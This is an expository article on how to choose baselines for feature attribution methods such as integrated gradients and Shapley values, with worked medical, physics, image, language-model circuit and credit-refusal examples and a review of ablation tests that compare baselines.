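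The conditional version also gave non-zero attributions to unused features in a linear model of diabetes progression, which used only three of its ten features. It also fails to distinguish between features when measurements are so precise that no two patients share a value. Any one feature then identifies the patient, so the first feature in an ordering gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same attribution.

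The conditional version mixes facts about the model with facts about the data, which is a serious defect in a method for explaining models. An auditor could conclude that a model uses sex when it only uses something correlated with sex. Random baselines avoid this, but they sometimes give the model combinations of values that no patient has. The argument about guessing therefore supports starting from the average score more strongly than it supports any particular method of getting from that score to the patient's.

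### The average of whom?

When Chen and colleagues compared a 74-year-old man with other older men instead of the general population, sex lost its attribution and physical activity gained importance. They generalized this approach by using the k-means algorithm to group similar people by a few features that the user picks. In their mortality data, they formed eight groups by age and sex. They then explained each person's prediction by comparing that person with the members of the group whose center was nearest.

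They recommend grouping people by features that are meaningful but can't be changed. People can't lower their risk by becoming younger, so an explanation based largely on age is of little use to them. Comparing people within the same group also produces fewer strange combinations, such as an old man's blood pressure in a young woman's record. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly advise explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, so that the credit goes to features the applicant can change, such as a missing high school diploma.

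Subgroups weaken the claim that the average is free of opinion, though, because someone has to decide which features define a group and how many groups to make. The older men in Chen and colleagues' example were 62 to 75, so a man of 61 would fall into a different group and could get a noticeably different explanation from a man of 62. There is also no natural point at which to stop narrowing the group, and once everyone in it is just like the patient, every attribution is zero.

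The average also depends on the mix of outcomes in the data. Suppose half the patients behind the hospital's averages needed intensive care and had a mean creatinine of 1.9 and a mean lactate of 2.6, while the other half averaged 1.3 and 1.4. The overall averages are then 1.6 and 2.0, as before. If the hospital instead uses a reference group in which only one patient in ten needed intensive care, the averages fall to 1.36 and 1.52. Creatinine's attribution for the patient at 1.4 changes from −0.4 to +0.08, and the total rises from +0.6 to +1.56. Developers often balance the classes before training a model, so the training average may describe a population that doesn't exist outside the training data.

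In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, the physicists Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from background collisions, which known physics can explain. They wanted to know what sets the heavy-quark collisions apart from the background, so they used the average of background collisions only as their baseline. A single background collision would have been a poor baseline because, if it happened to have a high total momentum, that feature would get little credit.

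The background consists of ten processes, some far more common than others. Bardhan and colleagues drew 200 events, about 20 from each process, and averaged the attributions first with equal weight for each process and then with weights proportional to how often it occurs. Total momentum ranked first both times. The masses of certain particle jets ranked in the top five with equal weights but much lower with realistic weights. Those masses don't separate the two kinds of event well, so the realistic weights gave the more believable ranking. Equal weights would still suit a physicist who cares as much about a rare process as a common one.

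### Average features and impossible averages

When the baseline is the mean input, a feature that equals its mean gets no attribution. Higgs and colleagues consider this right, because a value near the mean barely moves a prediction away from the average. That is true of a linear model but can fail when risk is U-shaped. Suppose half the ward has a dangerously low potassium of 3 and half has a dangerously high 5. A patient with a healthy 4 is exactly average, so the mean input gives potassium an attribution of 0. Using each patient as a baseline and averaging the attributions gives −1, which correctly shows that this patient's potassium makes them safer than everyone else on the ward.

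Using many baselines also helps with the blind spot for colors. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small photographs, using either an all-black image or 1,000 random training images as baselines. Dark pixels received little attribution with the black baseline, even where they made up much of the picture, but a large share with the random images. With many baselines, the empty middle of a handwritten zero also received credit, which is correct because filling it in would change the shape.

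Higgs and colleagues' test system illustrates a more basic problem with the mean input. This chaotic system, called Lorenz-63, consists of three equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state loops around one wing of a butterfly shape and switches to the other wing at irregular intervals. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so in the long run both average zero. But if x and y are ever both zero, the first two equations keep them at zero, and z decays to zero as well. A system that keeps looping can therefore never pass through its mean state.

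Higgs and colleagues trained a network that forecasts this system a short time ahead almost perfectly, and explained it using the mean state as the baseline. Integrated gradients gave all three variables little importance near the center of the butterfly, where x and y are close to their averages. But a small change to x or y there decides which wing comes next, and the plain gradients were largest in that region. The two results are compatible, but a forecaster who took a low attribution to mean that a measurement hardly matters would be badly mistaken. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest other baselines, such as the usual conditions for that day of the year or another forecast.

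Average photographs have a similar problem. Shih and colleagues point out that objects appear in different places in different pictures, so the average of many photographs is often close to a uniform blur. They present this as an objection to expected gradients, but it applies mainly to using the mean input as the baseline. Expected gradients interpolates between real photographs and the input, and its attributions match those from the blur only to the extent that the network behaves like a linear model. The intermediate points are still blends of two photographs, so the method doesn't avoid unnatural images altogether.

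### Replacing activations inside language models

Researchers who study how language models work internally also have to choose a baseline. A language model is a network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. The researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of internal components responsible for a particular behavior, and test it by removing components to see what changes. Later parts of the network still need the number that a removed component would output, called its activation, so researchers replace it with zero, its mean over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. The last option amounts to drawing one baseline from a set of real ones.

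Zero is as hard to justify as a baseline for activations as it is for blood sugar. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) see no reason to expect zero to be a neutral activation. Suppose a component outputs roughly 5 on every prompt. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, and the predictions may become much worse, even though a constant 5 would have worked just as well as the component. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) used means instead of zeros to avoid overstating a component's importance in this way.

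*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its mean over some reference prompts and the part specific to the current prompt. Replacing the activation with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only the specific part. A component that does the same essential job on every prompt therefore gets no credit under mean replacement, just as an input feature gets none when it equals its average. In the paper's early experiments on a small reasoning model, mean replacement often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words.

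For a language model, an average-value baseline depends on which prompts are averaged. Consider a model that completes "Anna and Tom talked, then Anna gave the book to" with "Tom". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its mean deletes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant. If the reference prompts are the same sentence with other names, the model keeps the information that a name comes next and loses only which name. If they are random web pages, it loses both. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the model's general training data, while Li and Subramani average over altered prompts for the same task, so researchers who agree on using the mean may still be testing different things.

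A mean taken from the wrong data can hide an effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) replaced the outputs of blocks in an image model with their means and compared the damage with that of a control change of equal magnitude. On enlarged images, the difference was 0.23 percentage points when the means came from images of the same size, but it vanished when they came from smaller images.

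Mean baselines are also inconsistent across layers. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organization about applying integrated gradients to hidden layers, points out that a layer's mean activation usually isn't what the layer would output if the previous layer were at its mean. Suppose a unit is −1 on half of all prompts and +1 on the other half, and the next unit applies ReLU to it. The first unit's mean is 0, and ReLU(0) is 0, but the second unit's mean is 0.5. Attributions measured from the means therefore don't add up across layers. Apollo Research had no principled solution. Using a real prompt as the baseline avoids the problem because its activations in every layer come from the same run, and averaging the attributions over many such prompts keeps them consistent across layers.

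How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the test. Li and Subramani removed circuits from five language models on six tasks. The drops in accuracy under zero and mean replacement had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of large components and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of individual neurons. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) first removed the circuit from a small language model, then kept only the circuit and replaced everything else.

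| Replacement | Removing the circuit changes the prediction | Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

The choice of baseline hardly affects the first test but strongly affects the second. Oskin explains that most of what the model's components contribute pushes against the predicted word. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes those contributions, so the circuit can produce the word simply because nothing outside it pushes the other way. With the mean or another input's values, much of that push remains, and the circuit usually fails to produce the word. The paper's best-known result, that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, also comes from setting the other components at that position to zero. Eight random components never produced the prediction, so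 the chosen eight clearly matter, but zeroing the rest may still have made the prediction easier to produce.

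## Which output is neutral, and must the baseline be realistic?

Supporters of the three baselines disagree about which output the attributions should start from and whether the baseline has to resemble a real input. These questions are separate, because a real patient can have any score and a set of impossible blood results can score exactly 50%.

### Five candidates for the neutral output

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient has a certain disease, and 2% of the patients it is used for have that disease. The model gives one patient a 20% chance. That is ten times the average risk, but the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Should the attributions add up to a positive number or a negative one?

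Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline's score, a probability, to be near zero. A doctor who prefers an expert reference would start from the model's output for a healthy person, say 0.1%. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues for the base rate, which is 2%. Izzo and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, which should be 1/(1 + 9) = 10% for a hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, start from equal probabilities for all classes, or 50% each when there are two.

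| Neutral output | Probability | Log-odds | Total to explain, in percentage points | Total to explain, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0.01% | −9.2 | +20.0 | +7.8 |
| Healthy person | 0.1% | −6.9 | +19.9 | +5.5 |
| Base rate | 2% | −3.9 | +18.0 | +2.5 |
| Hospital's threshold | 10% | −2.2 | +10.0 | +0.8 |
| Equal probabilities | 50% | 0 | −30.0 | −1.4 |

The attributions explain why the patient's risk is so low if the baseline gives equal probabilities, but why it is so high if any of the other baselines is used.

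The gap between 2% and 50% is 3.9 in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of 49. By Bayes' rule, a doctor who starts at 2% needs test results that are 49 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones to reach 50%. For a disease this rare, a patient at 50% has alarming results, so treating those results as an absence of evidence is odd.

The scale also matters. In probabilities, the first three rows of the table are nearly the same, so the choice among them matters little. In log-odds, they range from 2.5 to 7.8. "Near zero" is also ambiguous in log-odds, because a probability of 0.01% is −9.2 and one of 0.001% is −11.5. Hentschel prefers log-odds because the final conversion to probabilities is the same for every input, so it adds nothing the model has learned, and it flattens differences near 0% and 100%.

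### The argument for the base rate

Hentschel defines the neutral output as the best single prediction for every case, made without looking at any of them. This is the average outcome for a model that estimates a quantity, and the frequency of each class for a classifier. Log loss, a common score for probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the outcome occurs in 2% of patients, predicting 2% for every patient gives an average log loss of 0.098, the lowest of any constant prediction, while predicting 50% gives 0.693.

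Hentschel concludes that every starting point other than the base rate brings in extra information. A threshold brings in how serious each kind of mistake is, and a healthy reference brings in medical knowledge. This is true, but the base rate brings in information too, because someone has to count the cases in a particular population. Martino and Tschiatschek avoid this by starting where the model's output favours no class. Their choice suits someone who wants to know everything that moved the model towards its answer, including what it learned about how common each class is. Hentschel's suits someone who already knows how common the disease is and wants to know what is special about this patient, which describes most doctors.

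The candidates for the neutral output can coincide. If developers train the disease model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the base rate in the training data is 50%. The model's log-odds are then 3.9 too high for the real population, so an output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 2%. Izzo and colleagues balanced the classes in their credit-card sample and set the threshold at 50%, so their experiment on that sample can't show whether the threshold is a better starting point than the base rate.

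Even "the base rate" is ambiguous in log-odds. Suppose that out of every 21 patients, the model gives 20 a probability of 0.1% and one a probability of 40%. The average probability is 2%, or −3.9 in log-odds. But the average of the 21 log-odds is −6.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14%. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* uses −3.9. Its companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), uses −6.6, as does random-baseline Shapley when the output is in log-odds. The two starting points differ by 2.7, which is more than the 2.5 between the base rate and the prediction for the patient at 20%.

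### Finding inputs with a neutral output

As with the decision boundary, many inputs usually share any given output. Hentschel uses a weighted collection of real ones:

1. Compute the gap r_i between the model's output for each data point and the neutral output.
2. Give each data point a weight proportional to exp(−½(r_i/τ)²), where τ sets how quickly the weights fall as the gap grows.
3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average output is exactly neutral.
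4. Compute integrated gradients against each data point and take the weighted average.

Hentschel's test function shows how this differs from the usual averages. Let f = (x_1 − 1)² + x_2, where the features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the mean input (0, 0) is only 1. We can use each method to explain that input.

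| Baseline | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All data points, averaged | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Data points with an output near 2, averaged | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

Using the mean input as the baseline can't explain why that input scores below average, because attributions are then measured from its own output. The other two methods account for the shortfall of 1 but divide it differently. Data points that score 2 have an average x_2 of about 0.44, so part of the shortfall is attributed to x_2 in the last row.

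Hentschel calls the difference between the last two rows a bias in expected gradients. It is a bias only if the goal is to compare a patient with people whom the model considers average, as Hentschel does. Comparing the patient with everyone is equally legitimate, and it doesn't make the choice of baselines depend on the model.

The mean input can also fail to produce the neutral output on real data. Hentschel trained a network to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa. The average log price in the training data corresponds to about $165,000, but the network predicted about $154,500 for a house with average features.

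A very accurate classifier may give almost no real inputs a neutral output. Hentschel's classifier of handwritten digits is right 98% of the time, and nearly every image gets a confident answer. A neutral image would get about 10% for each of the ten digits. Hentschel's weights are spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images. If the network had given the correct digit only 10% on all of those, its log loss on the training images would be at least 0.6, but its log loss on new images is 0.062. Most of the 341 must therefore be confidently classified digits whose outputs are neutral only on average. This weakens the claim that the method compares an image with ones that are uninformative to the model.

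### One class against another

Mamalakis and colleagues argue that scientists have less need to choose among baselines when explaining a classifier. When a network estimates a temperature, a scientist has to pick a baseline to set what the estimate is compared with. In classification, the other classes already provide that comparison, so Mamalakis and colleagues think a single baseline with no information should be enough. They credit Sundararajan and colleagues with recommending one that makes all classes equally likely.

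Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. With 1,000 classes, a near-zero score is almost the same as equal probabilities, which are 0.1% each. With two classes, equal probabilities are 50% each, and the two recommendations are as far apart as the top and bottom rows of the first table, so even the user of a yes-or-no classifier has to choose between them.

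With three or more classes, a single baseline fails for another reason. Shih and colleagues distinguish "why A?" from "why A rather than B?", using a classifier of apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness is a good reason to call a fruit an apple, but not to call it an apple rather than an orange, because both are round.

The baseline has to change with the question, as a simple invented model shows. In this model, each fruit has a roundness, a redness and an orangeness between 0 and 1. The apple score is roundness × redness, and the orange score is roundness × orangeness. A red apple has the values (1, 1, 0). With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 of the apple score to roundness and 0.5 to redness.

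To explain why the apple isn't an orange, we can attribute the apple score minus the orange score. With the zero baseline, the orange score stays at zero all along the path because the apple has no orangeness. The attributions are therefore the same as before, and roundness still gets half the credit. If the baseline is instead a typical orange, (1, 0, 1), the difference rises from −1 to +1. Redness gets +1, the lack of orangeness gets +1 and roundness gets 0, which is the right answer.

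Shih and colleagues therefore use a different baseline for each alternative class. Their method, GANMEX, looks for an image x̃ that is close to the input, realistic, and a member of the target class t. In principle it minimizes

‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S_t(x̃)

where R(x̃) is the probability that the image is realistic and S_t(x̃) is the classifier's probability for class t. In practice, a generative adversarial network produces the image. This is a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Shih and colleagues add the classifier they are explaining as a fixed judge of whether the image belongs to class t. Without it, the baselines would depend only on what oranges look like and not on what this classifier thinks an orange is.

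The last term of the formula falls from 0.69 when the classifier gives class t a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%, so the search favors points past the boundary, inside the other class. Morasso and colleagues would object, since they want the baseline exactly on the boundary. But with ten classes there can be 45 boundaries, one for each pair. Hentschel points out that having this many classes also defeats Izzo and colleagues' method of putting every feature at the same quantile. The method adjusts a single quantile, which can satisfy only one of the nine conditions that a neutral output for ten classes imposes.

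*FRInGe* chooses a neutral prediction instead of a baseline input. Martino and Tschiatschek define this prediction as 1/C for each of C classes, because that distribution has the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They plan a route to it from the model's actual prediction. The square roots of a set of probabilities have squares that add up to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. The route is the shortest arc between the points for the two predictions. If the model predicts 90% and 10% for two classes, the halfway point is about 72% and 28%. The algorithm changes the image a little at a time so that the model's prediction follows this route, and adds up the gradients along the way.

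The search may stop before it reaches the neutral prediction, in which case the attributions add up to the difference from the prediction where it stopped. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow other targets, including a tie between two chosen classes. Mamalakis and colleagues are right that the classes provide the alternatives, but someone still has to choose which one to compare against. Martino and Tschiatschek's method moves that choice from the input to the output, where it is easier to state.

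### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders face this choice when they explain why they refused an application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require them to disclose their principal reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. For lenders that add up points for each factor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts two ways of selecting those reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or it can make the same comparison with the average of all applicants.

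For a model that adds up points, both are feature attributions with an average-value baseline. The first averages over people close to the decision boundary, and the second averages over everyone. The following invented example uses a passing mark of 170.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 53 | 3 | 75 | 25 |
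| Debt compared with income | 30 | 44 | 14 | 46 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 37 | 12 | 40 | 15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 35 | 40 | 5 | 57 | 22 |
| Total | 140 | 174 | 34 | 218 | 78 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are debt and length of credit history under the first method, and payment history and recent applications under the second. Both lists are acceptable. The applicant's payment history is poor, but this lender gives loans to people whose payment histories are almost as poor. An applicant who wants to pass next time would probably learn more from the first list.

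The CFPB doesn't require a particular number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. It also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Hentschel suggests comparing a refused application with all accepted ones, which should come close to the second method if the lender accepts most people. A comparison with a perfect application, the lender's equivalent of a healthy patient, would need checking. A baseline of zero points would be useless, because every factor that earned the applicant points would count in their favour.

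The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programs, but none to the rules on reasons for refusal. The commentary still allowed both comparisons in August.

### Why an unrealistic baseline is risky

Training does little to determine a network's output far from its training data, so two networks can give the same output on every realistic input but different outputs on unrealistic ones.

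Suppose nurses take every patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. Model A uses the average of the two readings and model B uses only the first, so the two models give the same output for every patient. The predictions to explain are those for a patient with readings of (39, 39).

| Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (37, 37), realistic | 1 and 1, total 2 | 2 and 0, total 2 |
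| (37, 39), unrealistic | 1 and 0, total 1 | 2 and 0, total 2 |

Both models have the same total to explain with the realistic baseline, but with the unrealistic one even the total depends on the model's output for a case that never occurs. In a large network, that output may be an accident of training.

In the example, every point on the path from (37, 37) to (39, 39) is realistic, but the models still split the total differently between the two readings. This is because a gradient measures what happens when one reading changes without the other, and the data contain no such change. A realistic baseline therefore does more to keep the total reliable than to keep the split reliable.

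All three kinds of baseline can be unrealistic. The nearest boundary point of an image classifier is typically an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Tiny changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the log-odds are linear in these numbers, each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A change of one step is too small to see, but moving every number one step in the direction that lowers the log-odds reduces them by 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9. This lowers a probability of 99% to about 21%.

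Real networks aren't linear, but attacks on them exploit the same accumulation of tiny changes. A photograph of a dog altered just enough to reach the network's decision boundary still looks like a dog. Attributions against that baseline show which imperceptible changes the network is sensitive to, which is useful for studying its weaknesses but doesn't explain what distinguishes a dog from something else. Shih and colleagues include realism in their search because otherwise the closest member of another class could easily be an unrealistic image.

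A mean can be impossible too, even in a table with three columns. If one person is 1.5 m tall and weighs 45 kg, and another is 1.9 m tall and weighs 108.3 kg, their body mass indexes are 20 and 30. The averages are 1.7 m, 76.65 kg and an index of 25, but anyone with that height and weight has an index of 26.5. A list of normal values, each from a different reference table, can be inconsistent in the same way.

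Baseline Shapley values also depend on mixtures of the patient's values and the baseline's, and these mixtures can be unrealistic even when the baseline is realistic. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such mixtures could distort the attributions. Hentschel acknowledges that a background of real, neutral cases makes the starting point realistic but not the mixtures. A baseline close to the patient's values helps because the mixtures then stay close to those values too.

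### The case for asking the model anything

Some researchers don't think the baseline must be realistic. A model is a function with an output for every input, and an explanation of the model can use any of those inputs. On this view, an explanation should find the difference between models A and B. If the first thermometer breaks, model B fails completely and model A is only half wrong. A hospital would want to know that before the thermometer breaks, and it can find out only by testing the models on readings that disagree.

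Hentschel traces this dispute through the literature on Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replace features without regard to their correlations, to explain the model itself. Aas, Jullum and Løland keep the replacements consistent with the data, as do Frye and colleagues. In 2020, Chen and colleagues described the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

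If every replacement must be realistic, features that the model doesn't use can get credit, as already seen with conditional expectations. Here, conditional expectations would give each reading half the credit in both models, even though model B ignores the second thermometer.

This could be a legal problem for lenders. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal based on a scoring system must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

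An attribution that stays close to the data does not necessarily reveal a real relationship in the world. Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that purely data-driven importance measures can produce spurious associations with only two features. One cause they identify is suppression. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor matters to the model even though it has no connection with the signal.

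It seems best to require a realistic baseline without requiring every input made by replacing features to be realistic. The baseline's output sets the total to be divided among the features, and that total means little if the output is accidental. The division should reflect what the model does with each feature, which requires changing features separately. Someone testing how a model handles broken equipment or fraudulent applications has good reason to use an unrealistic baseline too, since the test is about unrealistic inputs.

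### A healthy version near the threshold

The three views come closest to agreeing on a realistic, healthy version of the same patient that is near the decision threshold. Morasso and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues, and Shih and colleagues all want a realistic baseline close to the input, but differ mainly over whether it should be on the boundary or beyond it. Hentschel describes a similar method, Counterfactual SHAP (Albini and colleagues, 2022), which uses a set of generated cases near the boundary as baselines. As the model's outputs for these cases approach the threshold, the sum of the attributions approaches the difference between the patient's output and the threshold.

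Choosing a healthy baseline still conflicts with choosing one near the threshold. In the intensive-care model, a healthy person scores −2.2 and the threshold is 0. Someone at the threshold therefore has a 50% chance of needing intensive care and is clearly not well.

With integrated gradients, we can report both comparisons at once. The method adds up slopes along the straight line from the healthy person to the patient, so we can split the sum where the line crosses the threshold, at a creatinine of about 1.27 and a lactate of about 2.47.

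| Part of the line | Creatinine | Lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person to threshold | +0.73 | +1.47 | +2.2 |
| Threshold to patient | +0.27 | +0.53 | +0.8 |
| Whole line | +1.00 | +2.00 | +3.0 |

In a linear model, lactate accounts for two-thirds of the total in every row, so the doctor and the person who set the threshold disagree only about how much there is to explain. In a neural network, the shares can differ between the two parts. This can show, for example, that one feature accounts for most of the change up to the threshold and another for most of the change beyond it. The two parts still add up to the whole, provided they lie on the same line.

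For images, the crossing point on a straight line is a blend of two pictures. A generator that produces a series of progressively healthier scans would give a more realistic crossing point, but the path would be curved and could give different attributions from the straight line.

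## What tests that compare baselines have found

Judging baselines by which attribution map makes the most sense is the simplest way to compare them, but it can be misleading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example with images of handwritten digits, altered so that a patch in the top left corner is brighter for higher digits. A network trained on these images classifies more than 99% of them correctly and relies heavily on the patch. Expected gradients correctly highlights the patch, but an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traces the digit itself and looks like the better explanation.

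Most researchers therefore use *ablation tests*. They rank the features by attribution, remove the highest-ranked ones, and measure how far the prediction or the accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the model relies on those features. But researchers also have to choose a value to replace each removed feature, and that value is itself a baseline.

### Early ablation tests

The main tests that compare baselines directly are early evidence, since they date from 2020 and 2021 and used networks that are small or old by current standards. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. The baselines included random noise, a blurred copy of the photograph and a sample of training images. The paper removed the top-ranked pixels in two ways, by replacing them with an average value or by blurring them.

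Training images and uniform random noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, an early sign that the replacement value can favour a matching baseline. Another test in the article removed a whole box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about the same in this test, and only slightly better than random scores, probably because the object is usually in the middle of a photograph, where random scores are also centred.

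Izzo and colleagues tested their own quantile-based boundary baseline against four others: zeros, the mean input, a sample of data points with the attributions averaged, and the data point farthest from the input. They generated 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent features and a curved border between two classes. These features had a mean of zero, so the zero and mean baselines were nearly identical. They also used records of credit-card clients, some of whom had defaulted, and cut the 29,351 records to about 300 to keep the computation manageable.

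In one test, Izzo and colleagues removed features in order of importance and tracked the absolute value of the log-odds, averaged over many cases. This average fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data only with the boundary baseline. They conclude that only this baseline, of the five, converges to a meaningful representation of missing information.

Most of this result follows from the definition of a boundary baseline, which has log-odds of zero. Replacing every feature leaves only the baseline, so the log-odds must become zero. In the intensive-care model, the patient has log-odds of 0.8. Replacing both blood results with a boundary baseline gives 0, and replacing them with the hospital's averages gives 0.2. Replacing them with a healthy person's values gives −2.2, so in this last case the absolute value rises from 0.8 to 2.2. An expert reference would fail this test because the model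 gives a healthy person strongly negative log-odds.

The steadiness of the decline is better evidence, because the definition doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a patient's attributions against a boundary baseline are +3.0 and −2.2. Removing the first feature changes the log-odds from 0.8 to −2.2, so the absolute value rises before removing the second feature brings it to zero. Cases like this were evidently not common enough to interrupt the decline in the averages.

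Izzo and colleagues also ran a test called remove and retrain (ROAR), which replaces the most important features with their averages, trains a new network on the altered data and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new network can learn that the replaced values carry no information, a drop in performance should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. On the synthetic data, the sample of data points did best, followed by zeros and the boundary baseline. The boundary baseline did best on the credit-card data, but with only about 300 clients, that result could easily be due to chance. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the sample and the boundary baseline rank features about equally well.

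Retraining also has a weakness. Suppose two features are almost identical and the model uses only one of them. A correct attribution gives that feature all the credit, but removing it barely reduces a retrained network's performance, because the network learns to use the other feature instead. The correct attribution then gets a low score. This problem doesn't arise in the synthetic data, where the features are independent, but it does in most real data.

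Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest early test on tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They used five datasets with 11 to 561 features each, covering movement sensors, card fraud, crime rates in American communities, spam emails and defendants' risk of reoffending. They combined six types of baseline with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model. They then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

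No baseline was best overall. A constant, a blurred copy, the input with added noise, and a sample of training data generally did well. Uniform noise and the farthest data point often did little or no better than a random control. For uniform noise, this contradicts the test on photographs, where it was among the best. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise is poorly suited to tables whose features have very different distributions, and that the farthest data point may be an outlier.

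The test provides less evidence about the zero baseline than it seems to, because Haug and colleagues standardized the continuous features, which put a constant baseline of zero close to the mean input. Comparing it with the sample of training data therefore largely meant comparing two average-value baselines. They performed similarly, which isn't surprising for networks with a single hidden layer, since the two procedures give identical results when a model is linear.

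Haug and colleagues left out the decision boundary baseline because it existed only for certain networks and they knew of no open-source code for it. They did not include an expert reference either. Their results are a reason to avoid extreme baselines for tabular data, but they don't help in choosing between a decision boundary, an expert reference and an average.

### Tests with a known answer

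We would not need an ablation test if we knew the correct attributions in advance. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to create such cases by writing formulas whose correct baselines they could work out.

Ren and colleagues define a correct baseline in terms of combinations of features. A network that recognizes birds might respond to a forehead, eyes and a beak only when all three are present. Removing the forehead should then remove this combination's effect completely. If the replacement only blurs the forehead, part of the effect remains, and the explanation needs extra combinations to account for it. They therefore look for the baseline that explains the model with the fewest combinations.

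The function f = (x_1 − 2)(x_2 − 3) equals 1 at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), changing one feature alone leaves f at zero, so the whole effect comes from changing both together, and each feature gets a baseline Shapley value of ½. With the baseline (1, 1), f starts at 2 and falls to −2 if only x_1 changes, or to −1 if only x_2 changes. The baseline Shapley values are −1 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, which Ren and colleagues call incorrect.

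Enumerating every combination of features takes far too long for a large model, so researchers learned the baseline by gradually adjusting it to shrink the effects of features acting alone or in small groups. They then measured how often different baselines gave the correct Shapley value, first for a set of formulas and then for a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits.

| Baseline | Correct for the formulas | Correct for the decision tree |
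|---|---|---|
| Zero | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Mean | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| Values drawn from the data, as in SHAP | 81.3% | 93.4% |
| Learned | 100% | 96.8% |

The learned baseline is clearly good at recovering the answers Ren and colleagues had in mind. The other rows are harder to interpret. Zero beats the mean on the formulas, but zero is the correct baseline for many of their features. Ren and colleagues added subtraction to the formulas so that zero wouldn't be correct for every feature.

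More seriously, the known answers depend on how absence is defined. One of the formulas contains the term −1.98x_6(x_4 − 0.94), and both features equal 1. The attribution to x_6 is −0.06 with the learned baseline and +0.87 with a baseline of zeros. Ren and colleagues consider the positive sign a mistake because the coefficient −1.98 is negative. But raising x_6 from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1.86 when x_4 is 0 and lowers it by 0.12 when x_4 is 1. These two changes average +0.87, so that is the right answer for someone who wants a comparison with zeros.

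Another term in the same formula is 1.15(x_5 − 0.91), for which the "correct" baseline is 0.91. Writing the term as 1.15x_5 − 1.0465 would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but 0.91 would no longer look special. These experiments therefore show that a computer can find the baseline that fits one definition of absence, but not that a doctor or a loan applicant should prefer that definition.

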